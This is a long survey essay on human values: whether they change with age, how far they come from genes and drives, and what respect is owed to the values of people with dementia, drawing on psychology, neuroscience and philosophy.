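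Leijen and colleagues attribute most differences between older and younger people to generation, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of them to age. The disagreement comes largely from their methods. Leijen and colleagues compared ages only within each generation, so the gap between a typical 21-year-old and a typical 68-year-old counted as generational. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used ten narrower birth groups and let age vary across them, and in their model few differences remained to attribute to generation.

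More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because a person's age is always the current year minus the year of birth. Suppose a value's importance rises by 0.02 with each year of age:

0.02 × age = 0.02 × current year − 0.02 × year of birth

The figures would be the same if ageing had no effect but everyone's rating rose by 0.02 each calendar year and was 0.02 lower for each later year of birth. When researchers follow the same people over time, year of birth can't explain the changes they find, because it stays fixed. But those people lived through the same financial crisis, terrorist attacks and elections, so ageing may not be the cause. Smallenbroek and Stanciu allowed for unemployment and economic growth, which removes only some of these influences.

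The disagreement about stability is partly about how large a change has to be to matter. Average values drift by a few tenths of a standard deviation over a decade or two, which can add up over a lifetime. People's relative positions appear to change much more, with a correlation of 0.44 between 2008 and 2020, but most of that drop had already appeared by 2009, when the correlation was 0.53. If people's values had kept changing at that rate, the correlation would have been close to zero by 2020. Much of the apparent change must therefore come from inconsistent answers or passing moods, and people's lasting priorities are more stable than the raw correlations suggest.

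### The values people hold most strongly

The values people care about most also differ in stability from the rest, which overall averages don't show. Lake and colleagues surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. Participants saw 21 sets of five values and chose the most and least important in each. The researchers estimated stability separately at low and high levels of importance. They did the same for personality traits, such as being sociable, using answers from 2,424 of these people.

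| Value or trait | Stability at a low level (20th percentile) | Stability at a high level (80th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Power over resources (value) | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Tradition (value) | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Stimulation (value) | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Caring for people close to one (value) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sociability (trait) | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Most of the 20 values were more stable when they were more important to people. By the usual measure, personality traits were more stable than values, with average correlations of 0.75 for traits and 0.55 for values. But at the 80th percentile, the averages were 0.74 for traits and 0.77 for values, so strongly held values were about as stable as personality traits.

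Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more often on values they care about, and that acting on a value strengthens it. The main exceptions were benevolence and security. Nearly everyone approves of these, so social pressure may lead people to act on them regardless of how much they personally care about them.

The choosing task might have produced the pattern if people answered carefully about their favourites and carelessly about everything else. Lake and colleagues reply that stability would then have dropped sharply just below the favourites, but it declined steadily. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, though they still want the result repeated with other kinds of questionnaire.

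### Parenthood, migration, war and the pandemic

If having a child often replaces a parent's central preferences, as Paul suggests, it changes the values that are usually hardest to change. *Value change in men and women entering parenthood* (2018) reports that new mothers' priorities shift towards conservation values, such as security and tradition. But Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020) note in *Does having children increase environmental concern?* that there is little evidence for the popular idea that parents become more concerned about the environment.

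Parents may also have differed from other people before they had children. *Implications of the Theory of Basic Human Values* describes research by Barber in which people who viewed having children positively had more of them within marriage, while those who favoured careers and luxury goods had fewer. PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals* reports that women who became mothers already cared less about status before their first child was born. A researcher who simply compared mothers with childless women would mistake this difference for an effect of motherhood.

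A new environment can also reinforce the values that led someone to choose it. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study in which researchers measured the values of English police trainees before training and nine months later. The results suggested that people who already consider a value important are more likely to develop it further.

Some changes in values seem to last. *Corona and value change* cites research that found lasting changes after people moved to a new country. It also cites a study in which completing an MBA increased self-oriented values and reduced concern for others. Migrants have to adapt to new surroundings every day, which gives a change time to become lasting.

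The effects of a sudden threat may not last as long. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* summarises a study of young Israelis during the 2006 war with Lebanon. Security, tradition and power became more important to them, while benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism became less important. Finnish adolescents rated security higher after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but their ratings soon returned to normal.

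*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of attempts to change values, suggests that an event can temporarily raise a value's rating by bringing it to mind, even if the person doesn't usually consider it important. Lasting change is more likely when the event is gradual and repeated. People may also rate safety higher during a war because they now believe their family is in danger, not because they value their family's safety more.

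The pandemic combined a sudden threat with months of disruption. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* suggests that the pandemic might have led people to reconsider what mattered to them, because it changed their habits, finances and relationships. Lake and colleagues include it among the crises that accompanied value change in adults. It is unclear how much of that change will last. The pandemic also complicates the Dutch results, because Leijen and colleagues' last survey was in 2020. Smallenbroek and Stanciu left that year out to avoid the pandemic's effects.

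### What twin studies attribute to genes

People who live through similar events still differ in what they value, and some of these differences are genetic. Researchers estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

genetic share = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

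Suppose identical twins' ratings of tradition correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins' at 0.25. Genes would then account for 30 per cent of the differences between people. Growing up in the same home would account for another 10 per cent, the rest of the identical twins' similarity. The remaining 60 per cent would come from whatever makes identical twins differ. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* points out that this includes measurement error as well as individual experience. Measurement error matters for values because people's answers vary so much from one year to the next. The method also assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values.

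According to Lake and colleagues, values and personality traits are heritable to a similar degree. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of young adults, attributes about 53 per cent of the differences in environmental concern to genes. Environmental concern is close to universalism but covers only part of it.

Some of the same genes influence both values and personality. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) scored people on many small genetic differences linked to neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. The relationship between these scores and people's values rose and fell in a wave around Schwartz's circle. This fits the idea that neighbouring values have something in common, but it doesn't show how the genes affect values.

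A heritable value can still change, because heritability measures how much genes explain the differences between people at one time and place. High heritability also does not make a value an innate drive. Genes could explain much of why some people care more about nature than others, even though nobody is born with an idea of nature. Thirst is an innate drive, yet genes may explain few of the differences in whether people get thirsty at all, because the genome builds the mechanism for thirst in practically everyone.

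## Whether values motivate independently of drives

People sometimes act against something they strongly want. A dieter turns down a cake she would enjoy, a smoker who wants to quit throws away a full packet, and a prisoner on hunger strike refuses food until he dies. In each case a value seems to override a drive or, for the smoker, an acquired craving. But the dieter's case may be one drive overriding another, since she may want to be slim so that other people will admire her, and the wish for admiration may be as innate as hunger.

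### Dieters choosing food

In the best-known study of such a conflict, published in 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel recruited dieters who enjoyed sweets and other junk food. The participants rated foods for taste and healthiness, and decided whether to eat each one while the researchers scanned their brains. Some usually turned down foods they found tasty but unhealthy, or accepted healthy foods they disliked, while others seldom did either.

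Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, summarise the scan results. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, reflected how much a person wanted to eat a food. It rose with both tastiness and healthiness in the self-controlled group, but only with tastiness in the other group. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher and further to the side, was more active when people successfully controlled themselves, and its activity had an indirect, negative relationship with ventromedial activity. Hare and his colleagues concluded that the dorsolateral region determines how far long-term aims such as health affect the ventromedial signal. In a later paper, *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*, the researchers note that the successful dieters also weighed both health and taste in their choices.

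Scholz and colleagues registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands. They replicated the ventromedial results, including the difference between the groups, but not the dorsolateral results, because the groups did not differ significantly in dorsolateral activity during successful self-control.

Only 15 of the 80 participants counted as self-controlled, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The size of the effects also depended on how the researchers analysed the scans, for example whether they used each person's most responsive point within a region or the region's average. Chen, He and colleagues (2018) did find the expected link in 41 female students (*Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control*). The dorsolateral region may well help people resist food, but it is unclear whether they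 need it to.

### One scale of worth or two systems

The ventromedial results suggest that the brain compares taste and health on a common scale. Researchers who favour this view describe self-control as an ordinary choice, in which a person adds up what an option offers:

worth of a food = (weight of taste × taste) + (weight of health × health)

Suppose chocolate scores 3 for taste and −2 for health, and an apple scores 1 for taste and 3 for health. If the weight of taste is always 1, the choice depends on the weight of health.

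| Weight of health | Chocolate | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Chocolate |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.75 | Chocolate |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Apple |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | Apple |

The taste scores are the same in every row. Someone who gives health more weight chooses the apple without needing a separate faculty of willpower to hold back her appetite.

Other studies support a common scale. According to the review *Food Decision-Making*, experiments have consistently found that the ventromedial region tracks the worth of money and other things as well as food. *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success* found that overlapping regions tracked a food's tastiness, its healthiness and its overall appeal, although some of its other results differed from earlier reports. Overlap is limited evidence for a common scale, because each point in a brain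 scan covers many neurons, and different ones could be responding to taste and to health.

One finding fits the idea of two systems better than that of a common scale. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* describes situations in which people try to follow a goal while their ventromedial activity keeps tracking taste. The dorsolateral region may then take over representing what a food is worth in light of the goal. This can take extra time, and its effects seem to fade once the person stops trying. A common scale therefore fits a dieter who has come to count health as a reason, but perhaps not one who is forcing herself to ignore the taste.

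A single scale can also produce a feeling of struggle. Byrnes points out that the idea of smoking attracts a smoker when she imagines the sensations, and repels her when she sees herself from the outside as someone trying to quit. She will probably have both thoughts, and their relative strength helps determine what she does.

Even if the brain compares all options on one scale, Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing still holds, because the scale measures only how strongly something attracts a person. The dieter may be drawn to health because she has thought about what matters in life or because she wants compliments, and her brain scan could look the same either way.

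### How far professed values guide behaviour

The Dutch experiment also shows that people's stated aims can be only loosely connected to what they do. All 80 participants said they were dieting to lose weight or maintain it, yet only 15 exercised self-control in at least half of the choices that called for it, and only six met the original study's stricter criteria. But most were not overweight, so they may have seen little reason to refuse a chocolate bar.

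The students in the ethics classes showed a similar gap between what they thought of factory farming and what they bought. But a broad value may influence other behavior even when it doesn't change one kind of purchase. A woman who values her health, for example, may eat badly and still exercise every day. Social pressure can also hide the influence of a value. If this pressure makes nearly everyone behave kindly, as Lake and colleagues suggest, people who care little about kindness will act much like those who care a lot.

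Byrnes expects professed values to have limited influence on behavior. He would identify someone's values by asking them and writing down the answer. But saying "I care about my family" is itself an action, and its appeal depends largely on how it will sound to the listener. The work of caring for the family comes later and has little effect on the decision to say so. People can therefore be sincere about their values and still not live up to them.

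Byrnes gives the example of a man who values being a good friend but is a bad one. He would expect the man to feel bad about this, deny it, avoid thinking about it or make excuses. If the man did none of these things, Byrnes would conclude that the man was lying or confused about his values. This is a sensible test, and it resembles the emotional accounts of valuing.

However, Byrnes is talking about what people say they value. Their answers leave out some of their values, such as Rafael's attachment to football, and include things they only wish they valued. Weak links between professed values and behaviour therefore don't show that valuing something has little effect on what people do.

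### Innate standards and cultural traditions

George Edgin Pugh, whose company worked on computerised decision systems, traced all human values to innate ones in his 1977 book *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. *Values and the Theory of Motivation* (Pugh, 1979) explains that an advanced decision system uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results of several possible actions, scores those results, and picks the action with the highest score. The system can't choose its own ultimate standard for scoring, so the designer has to supply one.

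In humans, evolution supplied the standard in the form of sensations such as pain, hunger, joy, sorrow, pride and shame. Pugh calls these primary values, though he acknowledges that most people would call them drives, emotions or sensations. He thinks they all contribute to a single scale of pleasure and displeasure. The brain attaches these values to an experience before the person is aware of it, much as it adds colour to what she sees, so the values seem to be part of the world.

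People seldom have time to work out how each action will eventually make them feel, so they learn rules of thumb, ethical principles and personal values, which Pugh calls secondary values. He compares them to the points that chess players assign to pieces. A player who knows that a queen is worth more than a bishop can judge an exchange without working out every later move, but the points are useful only if they help her reach checkmate, the only real aim of the game. Similarly, Pugh judges a principle such as honesty by whether it leads to results that people find desirable by their innate standards.

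Many of these results depend on other people. Pride and shame respond to admiration and scorn, so people want others to admire them. Pugh uses this to explain why a person may want to do what is easy but feel that he ought to do what his society expects. The rewards of selfishness usually come quickly, but a good reputation takes a long time to build.

The economist Friedrich Hayek objected in a 1978 lecture, later the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (Hayek, 1982), that Pugh recognises only innate values and those that result from rational thought. Hayek considered cultural tradition a third source, and the most important one. People follow many rules that nobody invented and whose purpose they don't understand. A group may adopt a practice by accident. If the practice helps the group prosper, the group grows, perhaps mainly by attracting outsiders, and the practice spreads.

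The woman at the office may have learned to keep promises this way. As a child, she heard that promises matter long before she could have worked out how much people's cooperation depends on them, and her parents may never have worked it out themselves.

Hayek also denied that traditions simply serve innate wants. He thought that civilisation became possible because learned rules restrained instincts that had suited life in small bands. "What has made men good is neither nature nor reason but tradition," he wrote. He described people's rules as layers that often conflict: innate drives at the bottom, traditions from successive kinds of society above them, and a thin layer of deliberately chosen rules on top.

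Pugh replied that a cultural value becomes one of a person's secondary values when the person adopts it, though he conceded that his book had apparently not emphasised this enough. He added that people are strongly motivated to accept their society's values because they want its admiration and acceptance, and that this is why small children absorb those values so readily.

This reply explains why a child pays attention to tradition, but not why the tradition has its particular content. A wish for admiration would lead a child to be thrifty in one society and lavish in another. Hayek's argument also weakens the chess analogy. A player can check her points against the games she wins and loses, whereas a rule that spread because it helped groups may never have benefited the individuals who follow it. If a soldier stays at his post because his people despise deserters, and is killed, Pugh can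 say that the soldier dreaded shame more than death, but Pugh needs Hayek's traditions to explain why desertion was shameful.

Critics object that Hayek relies on selection between groups, which many biologists reject as an explanation of how traits evolve. The objection is less serious for customs than for genes, because outsiders can join a successful group or copy what it does. The lack of evidence is a bigger problem, since Hayek admitted that almost nothing is known about how the rules of early human groups developed.

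Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, treats both bodily sensations and social norms as stand-ins for natural selection, or "vicarious selectors", a term he takes from Donald Campbell. They rule out harmful actions before those actions can kill. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, may avoid being poisoned. Selectors that appeared later in evolution work further ahead, so that someone who sees a thorn bush can imagine the pain and walk round it. In humans, beliefs, concepts, reasoning and social norms supplement the bodily selectors and can help people deal with dangers and opportunities that nobody can yet perceive.

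Unlike Pugh, Heylighen denies that all these selectors contribute to a single score. They evaluate different aspects of a situation over different periods, and a person resolves conflicts between them through something like an inner discussion. The ventromedial results seem to favour Pugh, but the dieters were asked about only two qualities of food, and choosing a career involves far more factors. Heylighen argues that no physical system could calculate a total for every combination of considerations. The brain may still form a rough overall preference among the few options a person is thinking about, and the scans suggest no more than that.

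### Whether endorsed desires have a source of their own

Campolo thinks that reward learning alone is a poor model of human behaviour, and that values compete with other drives to determine what a person does. One piece of evidence is that people don't "wirehead", or stimulate their own brains to produce reward directly. A creature that cared only about reward would presumably do so if it could. Campolo thinks people don't because they consider other things worth doing.

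But reward learning can explain this too. The AI researcher Alex Turner, whom Campolo is answering, argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that lead to it without necessarily making the learner want reward itself. A woman who came to love gardening because it was rewarding may now want a garden, which she would not get from an electrode that stimulated reward in her brain. Campolo's explanation of how people come to care about others also starts with pleasure, pain and empathy, and Campolo admits to not yet having a clear idea of how the process works in detail.

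Byrnes holds that all motivation ultimately comes from innate drives, including social ones. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he tries to explain why it doesn't seem that way. He recalls someone telling him that urges come from human nature while desires come from reason. Byrnes disagrees that desires come from reason, but agrees that endorsed desires and urges mostly have different sources.

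Byrnes attributes most endorsed desires to a drive for approval. When a woman is with someone she likes or admires, she feels good if that person seems pleased with her and bad if the person seems displeased. Thoughts can trigger reward too, as in his spider example, so she gets a weaker version of these feelings when she imagines what the other person would think. He suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing.

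The drive for approval has the most influence on how people think about themselves. When a smoker imagines the taste of a cigarette, she isn't thinking about how she looks to anyone. But when she thinks of herself as a smoker, she is partly thinking about how others see her. If the people she admires look down on smoking, that thought is unpleasant, so she wants to be rid of the craving. In Byrnes's account, reward produces both the craving and the wish to lose it, but the wish comes mostly from the drive for approval.

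He illustrates this with a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If the person's friends admire the outdoor life and find reading embarrassing, the person will see walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if the friends admire well-read people and find walking alone embarrassing.

Approval may also explain how people stick to long-term plans. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she wants to be a doctor has never experienced the rewards of being one. Byrnes thinks her motivation nearly always comes from the approval she feels now, for example when she tells her friends about her plan or imagines telling them.

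This theory explains a lot with one mechanism, but nobody has yet identified the circuit it depends on. It is also unclear how often approval comes before values, because people choose whom to admire partly by what they already value. A student who comes to care about honesty may lose respect for a charming friend who lies, and then his approval will mean less to her. Byrnes would have to trace her new standard to someone else's approval or to another drive. He can appeal to other drives, such as the one behind compassion, but the more of them he needs, the less the drive for approval explains.

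People who care little about approval would be a better test. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths feel this reward very weakly or not at all. If he is right about endorsed desires, a sociopath should seldom object to a craving unless it interferes with something else he wants. He might try to give up smoking to live longer, but not because he dislikes being the kind of person who smokes. But if reflection can produce endorsed desires without approval, as Campolo's view suggests, some sociopaths should have them.

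### Secret kindness, conversion and hunger strikes

People sometimes do good deeds that nobody will discover, adopt beliefs that their community condemns, or starve themselves to death for a cause. All three seem hard to explain with innate drives. The table shows what each position implies about them.

| Position | Secret good deed | Conversion against one's community | Death by hunger strike |
|---|---|---|---|
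| Pugh | A learned rule still applies, but secrecy removes some of the reward | The convert expects better results from the new way of life | Pride, shame or anger outweighs hunger |
| Hayek | People follow the rule without needing to know its purpose | Another tradition has attracted an outsider | A learned rule restrains instinct |
| Campolo | The deed seems worth doing whether or not anyone knows | Reflection may be enough | The cause seems worth more than eating |
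| Byrnes | Imagined approval still provides some motivation | The convert usually admires someone outside the community | Real or imagined approval keeps the striker going |
| Heylighen | A norm the person has absorbed works without an audience | A belief or argument overrides a social norm | A mechanism that usually protects life leads to death |

Secret good deeds do not refute Byrnes's theory. Even if a woman is certain that nobody will find out what she does, her situation resembles others in which people did find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't immediately remove the fear. He accepts that the effect on behaviour may be very small, so his theory, like Pugh's, implies that people will do more good when others are watching. Campolo can accept this too, since people who value a deed for its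 own sake may also enjoy praise for it.

Byrnes would find it harder to explain a man who gives anonymously to a cause that everyone he admires considers foolish. Byrnes could say that the man imagines the approval of a historical figure, or that he admires people who think for themselves. Byrnes similarly argues that rebels almost always get their norms from somewhere else, perhaps from characters in films. But if any imagined admirer counts, no secret deed could be evidence against the theory. To test it fairly, researchers would have to ask people in advance whose opinions matter to them, then see whether they give less after learning that those people disapprove.

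The order of events can help explain why someone converted. If a man made friends outside his family's religion and then began to doubt it, the friends' approval may have changed his mind. If he lost his faith alone and met like-minded people only years later, reflection is the more likely explanation.

Pugh thinks that a religion or theory can't change people's basic motives, only the model of the world they use to predict the results of their actions. This fits a convert who starts praying because she now expects to go to heaven. It fits less well with someone who decides that even a real God would not deserve worship, because she can decide this without changing any of her predictions.

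Approval also can't explain how a value starts, since someone must hold it before others can admire it. Byrnes accepts a similar point about punishing people who break norms. He suggests that people first got angry with each other for non-social reasons, such as wanting different food for dinner. Others then learned to read anger at a behaviour as a sign of disliking it, so people could win approval by getting angry at whatever their friends disliked. New values could likewise start from some other drive and spread through approval.

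Hunger strikes show that people can resist a powerful drive until they die, but not what enables them to. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland while demanding treatment as political prisoners. The strikers had many admirers, and one striker, Bobby Sands, won a seat in Parliament during his strike. Approval could have sustained them, but so could the conviction that their cause was just. A striker whose friends all begged him to stop would be a better test. Byrnes would expect his resolve to weaken unless he had someone else to impress. Campolo would expect him to carry on unless his friends persuaded him that the cause was not worth dying for or that his death would not help it.

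Hunger strikes are hard to explain if values serve desirable sensations, as Pugh holds, or survival and reproduction, as Heylighen holds, because the striker gives up both his life and any pleasure it might still have brought him. Pugh allows that genetic variation sometimes produces people who are excessively altruistic. Heylighen allows that selectors can make mistakes, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that turns out to be poisonous. But the striker's choice is not this kind of mistake, because he knows that he is dying and is not trying to survive, whereas the animal doesn't know about the poison.

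### Why an origin in drives does not make values drives

Even if Byrnes is right that every value can be traced, through years of learning, to innate drives, people can still want what they value for its own sake. The hunger striker need not really want admiration, and the woman at the office need not really want her colleague to like her. Even ordinary desires can outgrow the reasons they began. A man may have started following a hockey team to please his father, but now he wants the team to win.

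Byrnes distinguishes drives from goals. He imagines having good news for someone called Zoe. He prefers to say that he wants to tell her because it will make her happy, which seems good to him, and that her liking him more as a result is incidental. An alternative theory is that he wants to tell her so that she will like him more.

He considers the disagreement minor because both theories predict roughly the same behaviour, but the difference matters for what a person values. Suppose someone else could tell Zoe sooner. A man who only wanted her to like him would prefer to wait and tell her himself, while a man who wanted her to be happy would have a reason to let the other person do it. An innate drive could have shaped both men's desires, but only the second man would care about Zoe's happiness for its own sake.

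Pugh's chess analogy also allows for this, although he uses it to show that secondary values serve primary ones. He says in a note that many chess programs make decisions using only secondary values, such as the points for pieces, and that in those programs the points act as primary values. People chose the points because they help to win games, but such a program could try to capture a queen without considering checkmate. Honesty could have a similar history. A girl might learn to tell the truth because it pleases her parents, and as an adult consider only whether what she is saying is true.

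A value's origin also doesn't determine what can change it. The woman at the office may first have kept promises to please her parents, but she now makes exceptions when she sees a good reason to. Reasons don't affect her hunger in this way.

Byrnes argues more convincingly that drives remain important, because reasoning can make people care about something only by connecting it to what they already care about. If someone told you that your trousers must have an even number of belt loops, you would ask why, and hearing that the number would otherwise be odd would not persuade you. But if someone told you that a principle would bring justice to the oppressed, you might be interested, because justice already appeals to you. Byrnes adds that this appeal must ultimately come from innate social drives.

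He may be right about this, but an argument can still appeal to another value. If someone supports a new law because it is just, justice is her reason, whatever made her care about justice in childhood. She could also use justice to criticise the desires that helped make her care about it. For example, she might decide that her wish for approval has made her too lenient with her friends.

Some apparent values are only ways of satisfying a drive. A man who raises money for a hospice may quit as soon as a golf club offers him more admiration. If he keeps going after everyone has stopped noticing, he probably values the hospice. Whether he could continue without any reward, as Allport's view of adult motives suggests, is a separate question. Perhaps he would stop if he no longer felt proud of the work, but his goal is still to keep the hospice open.

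## Which beings can value

If a being can value things, others may owe it more than concern for its welfare. An owner doesn't wrong a hungry dog by giving it healthier food than it would choose. But it would be wrong to drag the woman at the office home to dinner, even if an early night would do her good, because she has decided to stay and keep her promise.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that competent adults have a right to make decisions about their own lives that other people think are bad for them. A smoker may go on smoking, and a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life. People who lack the capacity this right depends on still have a right to beneficence, meaning others must act in their best interests. Their preferences may help show what those interests are, but they have no right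 to make decisions that go against those interests.

Dworkin thought we respect people's choices because this allows them to shape their lives around their own convictions. We can't do so only because people know what is good for them, since we respect the choice to smoke even though many smokers agree that smoking isn't good for them. If Dworkin is right, a being has a right to have its choices respected only if it can have convictions and live by them. Dementia makes that hard to judge because it removes these abilities gradually and unevenly.

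### Margo's directive

Margo had Alzheimer's disease. She listened to the same songs over and over and did not remember her carers' names. She also liked to read and paint, and Andrew Firlik, who met her as a medical student, thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) describes how Dworkin used her case. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that, years earlier, Margo had written an advance directive, instructions for her future care, refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Should her doctors treat her if she now falls ill with something curable?

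Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished experiential interests from critical interests. People have experiential interests in whatever feels good, such as eating when hungry or sitting by a heater on a cold day. Critical interests come from judgements about what makes a life good. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (Hawkins, 2014) gives the example of a young man who wants to teach because he thinks teaching is a noble profession that suits him. Critical interests are close to values in the sense used here. Experiential interests include satisfying drives, but also pleasures such as Margo's painting.

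According to Hawkins, Dworkin assumes that critical interests matter more than experiential ones, and that Margo now has only experiential ones. But he holds that the critical interest behind her directive still counts, because it can be good for a person to get what she wanted even if she can't appreciate it. He concludes that it is best for Margo if her doctors let her die.

He also argued that people's autonomy extends to decisions they made before they became incompetent. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing transfusions, even ones he later asks for, and then begs for one. Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him if he is in his right mind, even if they are sure he will be appalled the next day. But if an accident has temporarily deranged him, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy. In either case he wants the blood now and would regret it later,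 but he can revoke the document only while he is competent. Margo's directive would likewise remain in force because she is no longer competent to revoke it.

The comparison has a weakness, because the deranged man would recover if he got the blood and have to live with something he considers worse than death, whereas Margo would never regret her treatment. Dworkin denies that regret is decisive, since the sane man would feel it too. But this shows only that future regret isn't enough to justify overriding a sane person's plea, and it may still be necessary to justify overriding the plea of someone who isn't competent.

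Hawkins rejects the claim that death would be best for someone like Margo. She imagines Rupina, who wrote a similar directive and now has Alzheimer's, but is mostly happy and fears dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for Rupina if she caught pneumonia. Byers (2020) explains in *Eudaimonia and well-being* that Hawkins holds nothing is good for a person unless it improves her experience or she regards it as good at the time. This is a strong reply to Dworkin's argument about welfare. Hawkins leaves open whether respect for Rupina's earlier choice should outweigh her welfare.

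### Valuing without a view of one's whole life

Dworkin thought that people at Margo's stage of dementia have no critical interests because they can no longer think of their lives as a whole. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputed this in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), where she argued that many people with dementia can still value things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having convictions and acting on them. Someone can keep the first ability after losing the second. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's, for example, may still believe that family matters but be too confused to work out what to do about it. Dworkin would conclude that she has lost her autonomy. Jaworska thinks her values still have authority over how others treat her, and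 that carers should help her act on them.

One of Jaworska's patients did not know what day it was, retained nothing new and got lost on the way to the bathroom. Yet she volunteered as a research subject because she believed she should "help her fellow man". Hirsch (2023), in *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents*, bases the case of Martha on her. Martha is especially content after taking part in research and becomes aggressive when staff turn her away.

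Sergeant and Hirsch draw several marks of valuing from Jaworska's work, which distinguish it from having a passing wish:

- The person judges what is best by some ideal, such as helping others.
- She has various emotions about the same thing, depending on what happens to it.
- Her concern lasts and can lead to stable intentions.
- It is more closely tied to her sense of who she is than her other desires are.

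Hirsch finds similar signs of caring in a three-year-old boy with a hamster. The boy soon forgets that he wanted sweets, but he worries that the hamster is ill when it hides, and before a holiday he makes his grandmother swear to check on it every day. Neither he nor the research volunteer needs to think about a whole life to care about something in this way.

As Sergeant points out, the volunteer may well meet Scheffler's conditions for valuing. She thinks helping people is good, treats it as a reason to take part and, if she is like Martha, has fitting emotions about it. Sergeant thinks Margo may qualify too, because she regularly seeks out what she enjoys. That is weaker evidence, since habit or pleasure could explain why someone returns to her paints every day. To value painting, Margo would need some sense that it was worth doing.

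What a patient values now might conflict with what she valued earlier. Suppose a woman once prized her independence above everything and refused treatment in advance, but now cares only about her family. Hawkins notes that this is a conflict between two critical interests, so someone could still argue that the earlier one should prevail. Jaworska gives authority to the present one as long as the woman can value at all. *Remaining True to Ourselves* describes a similar view, on which the capacity to value, care or find meaning gives a person's present perspective special standing.

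### Values lost to disease

In *Losing Rather than Choosing*, the ethicist Karin Jongsma (2020) defended advance directives against arguments like Jaworska's. According to Sergeant, Jongsma objects that people with dementia don't choose what they forget, so their remaining values are not the ones they have decided matter most. Jongsma contrasts them with an athlete who can no longer run after an accident and chooses to stop valuing running and develop new values, a choice the woman who once prized independence has not made.

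Sergeant replies that people choose few of their values and get the rest from parents, schools and chance meetings. Others respect a person's values because the person affirms them, not because the person chose them. Sergeant imagines Carl, whose grandmother had dementia and eventually stopped recognising him. Carl tells his doctor that he would not want life-extending care if he reached that stage. Then a car crash destroys his memories of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of his earlier wishes, Carl no longer cares whether he will recognise his family. He didn't choose this change, but it seems clear that his doctor should respect his new wishes.

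The example shows that a value change can deserve respect even if nobody chose it. But when someone explains Carl's old reasons to him, he can still understand and reject them. A patient with advanced dementia may be unable to do this. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* argues that the disease eventually destroys the capacities people need to re-evaluate their critical interests or form new ones.

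It also points out that people who write directives may not be worried about how dementia would feel. Byers describes Norman Cantor, who thinks that even a contented life with dementia would conflict with his idea of dignity, and who cares how others will remember him. Cantor's wishes concern a time when he may no longer share them, so forgetting them would not show that they were mistaken. That is a good reason to give his directive some weight, but it is less clear that the directive should outweigh what he values by then, especially if he wants to live.

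### A test of decision-making capacity

Doctors also have to decide whether patients can make their own decisions. In the United States, they usually ask whether a patient understands the relevant information, appreciates how it applies to her, can reason with it and can communicate a choice. A severely depressed patient may pass all four tests and refuse life-saving treatment only because nothing matters to her.

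Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) therefore propose a fifth test in *The ability to value*. They divide the ability to value into four parts, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to get a flu vaccine.

| Part of the ability | The vaccination | An impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Having values | She thinks her health and her household's health are important | A depressed patient doesn't care whether he lives or dies |
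| Having access to them | She considers them when she decides | Fear of needles blocks out a patient's wish for treatment |
| Reasoning with them | She weighs health against inconvenience | A patient with schizophrenia keeps agreeing to a pacemaker and then refusing it |
| Acting on the result | She gets vaccinated | A patient with an addiction decides not to use a drug, then gives in to the urge |

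An impairment would count against a patient's capacity only if it was substantial and resulted from a dysfunction of the brain or mind. Without the dysfunction requirement, doctors might mistake unusual values for an inability to value.

Only the first part is valuing in the sense used here. Frankfurt's unwilling addict values abstinence even though he fails to abstain, and Jaworska's research volunteer can value helping people even if she can't weigh the risks of a study. The proposal is therefore compatible with Jaworska's argument. A patient's ability to value something may give her present values authority over her care without qualifying her to make every decision alone.

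Anorexia is a harder case. Some patients report that the illness changed what they value. Such a patient could value thinness above her life, reason from that value and act on it. If we should respect any values a person affirms, as Sergeant suggests, we would have to respect hers. If we can discount hers because a disease produced them, we need to explain why we can't also discount values that dementia has changed. One difference is that anorexia may give a patient a new aim that destroys much else she cares about, whereas the woman with dementia cared about her family all along.

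### Other animals

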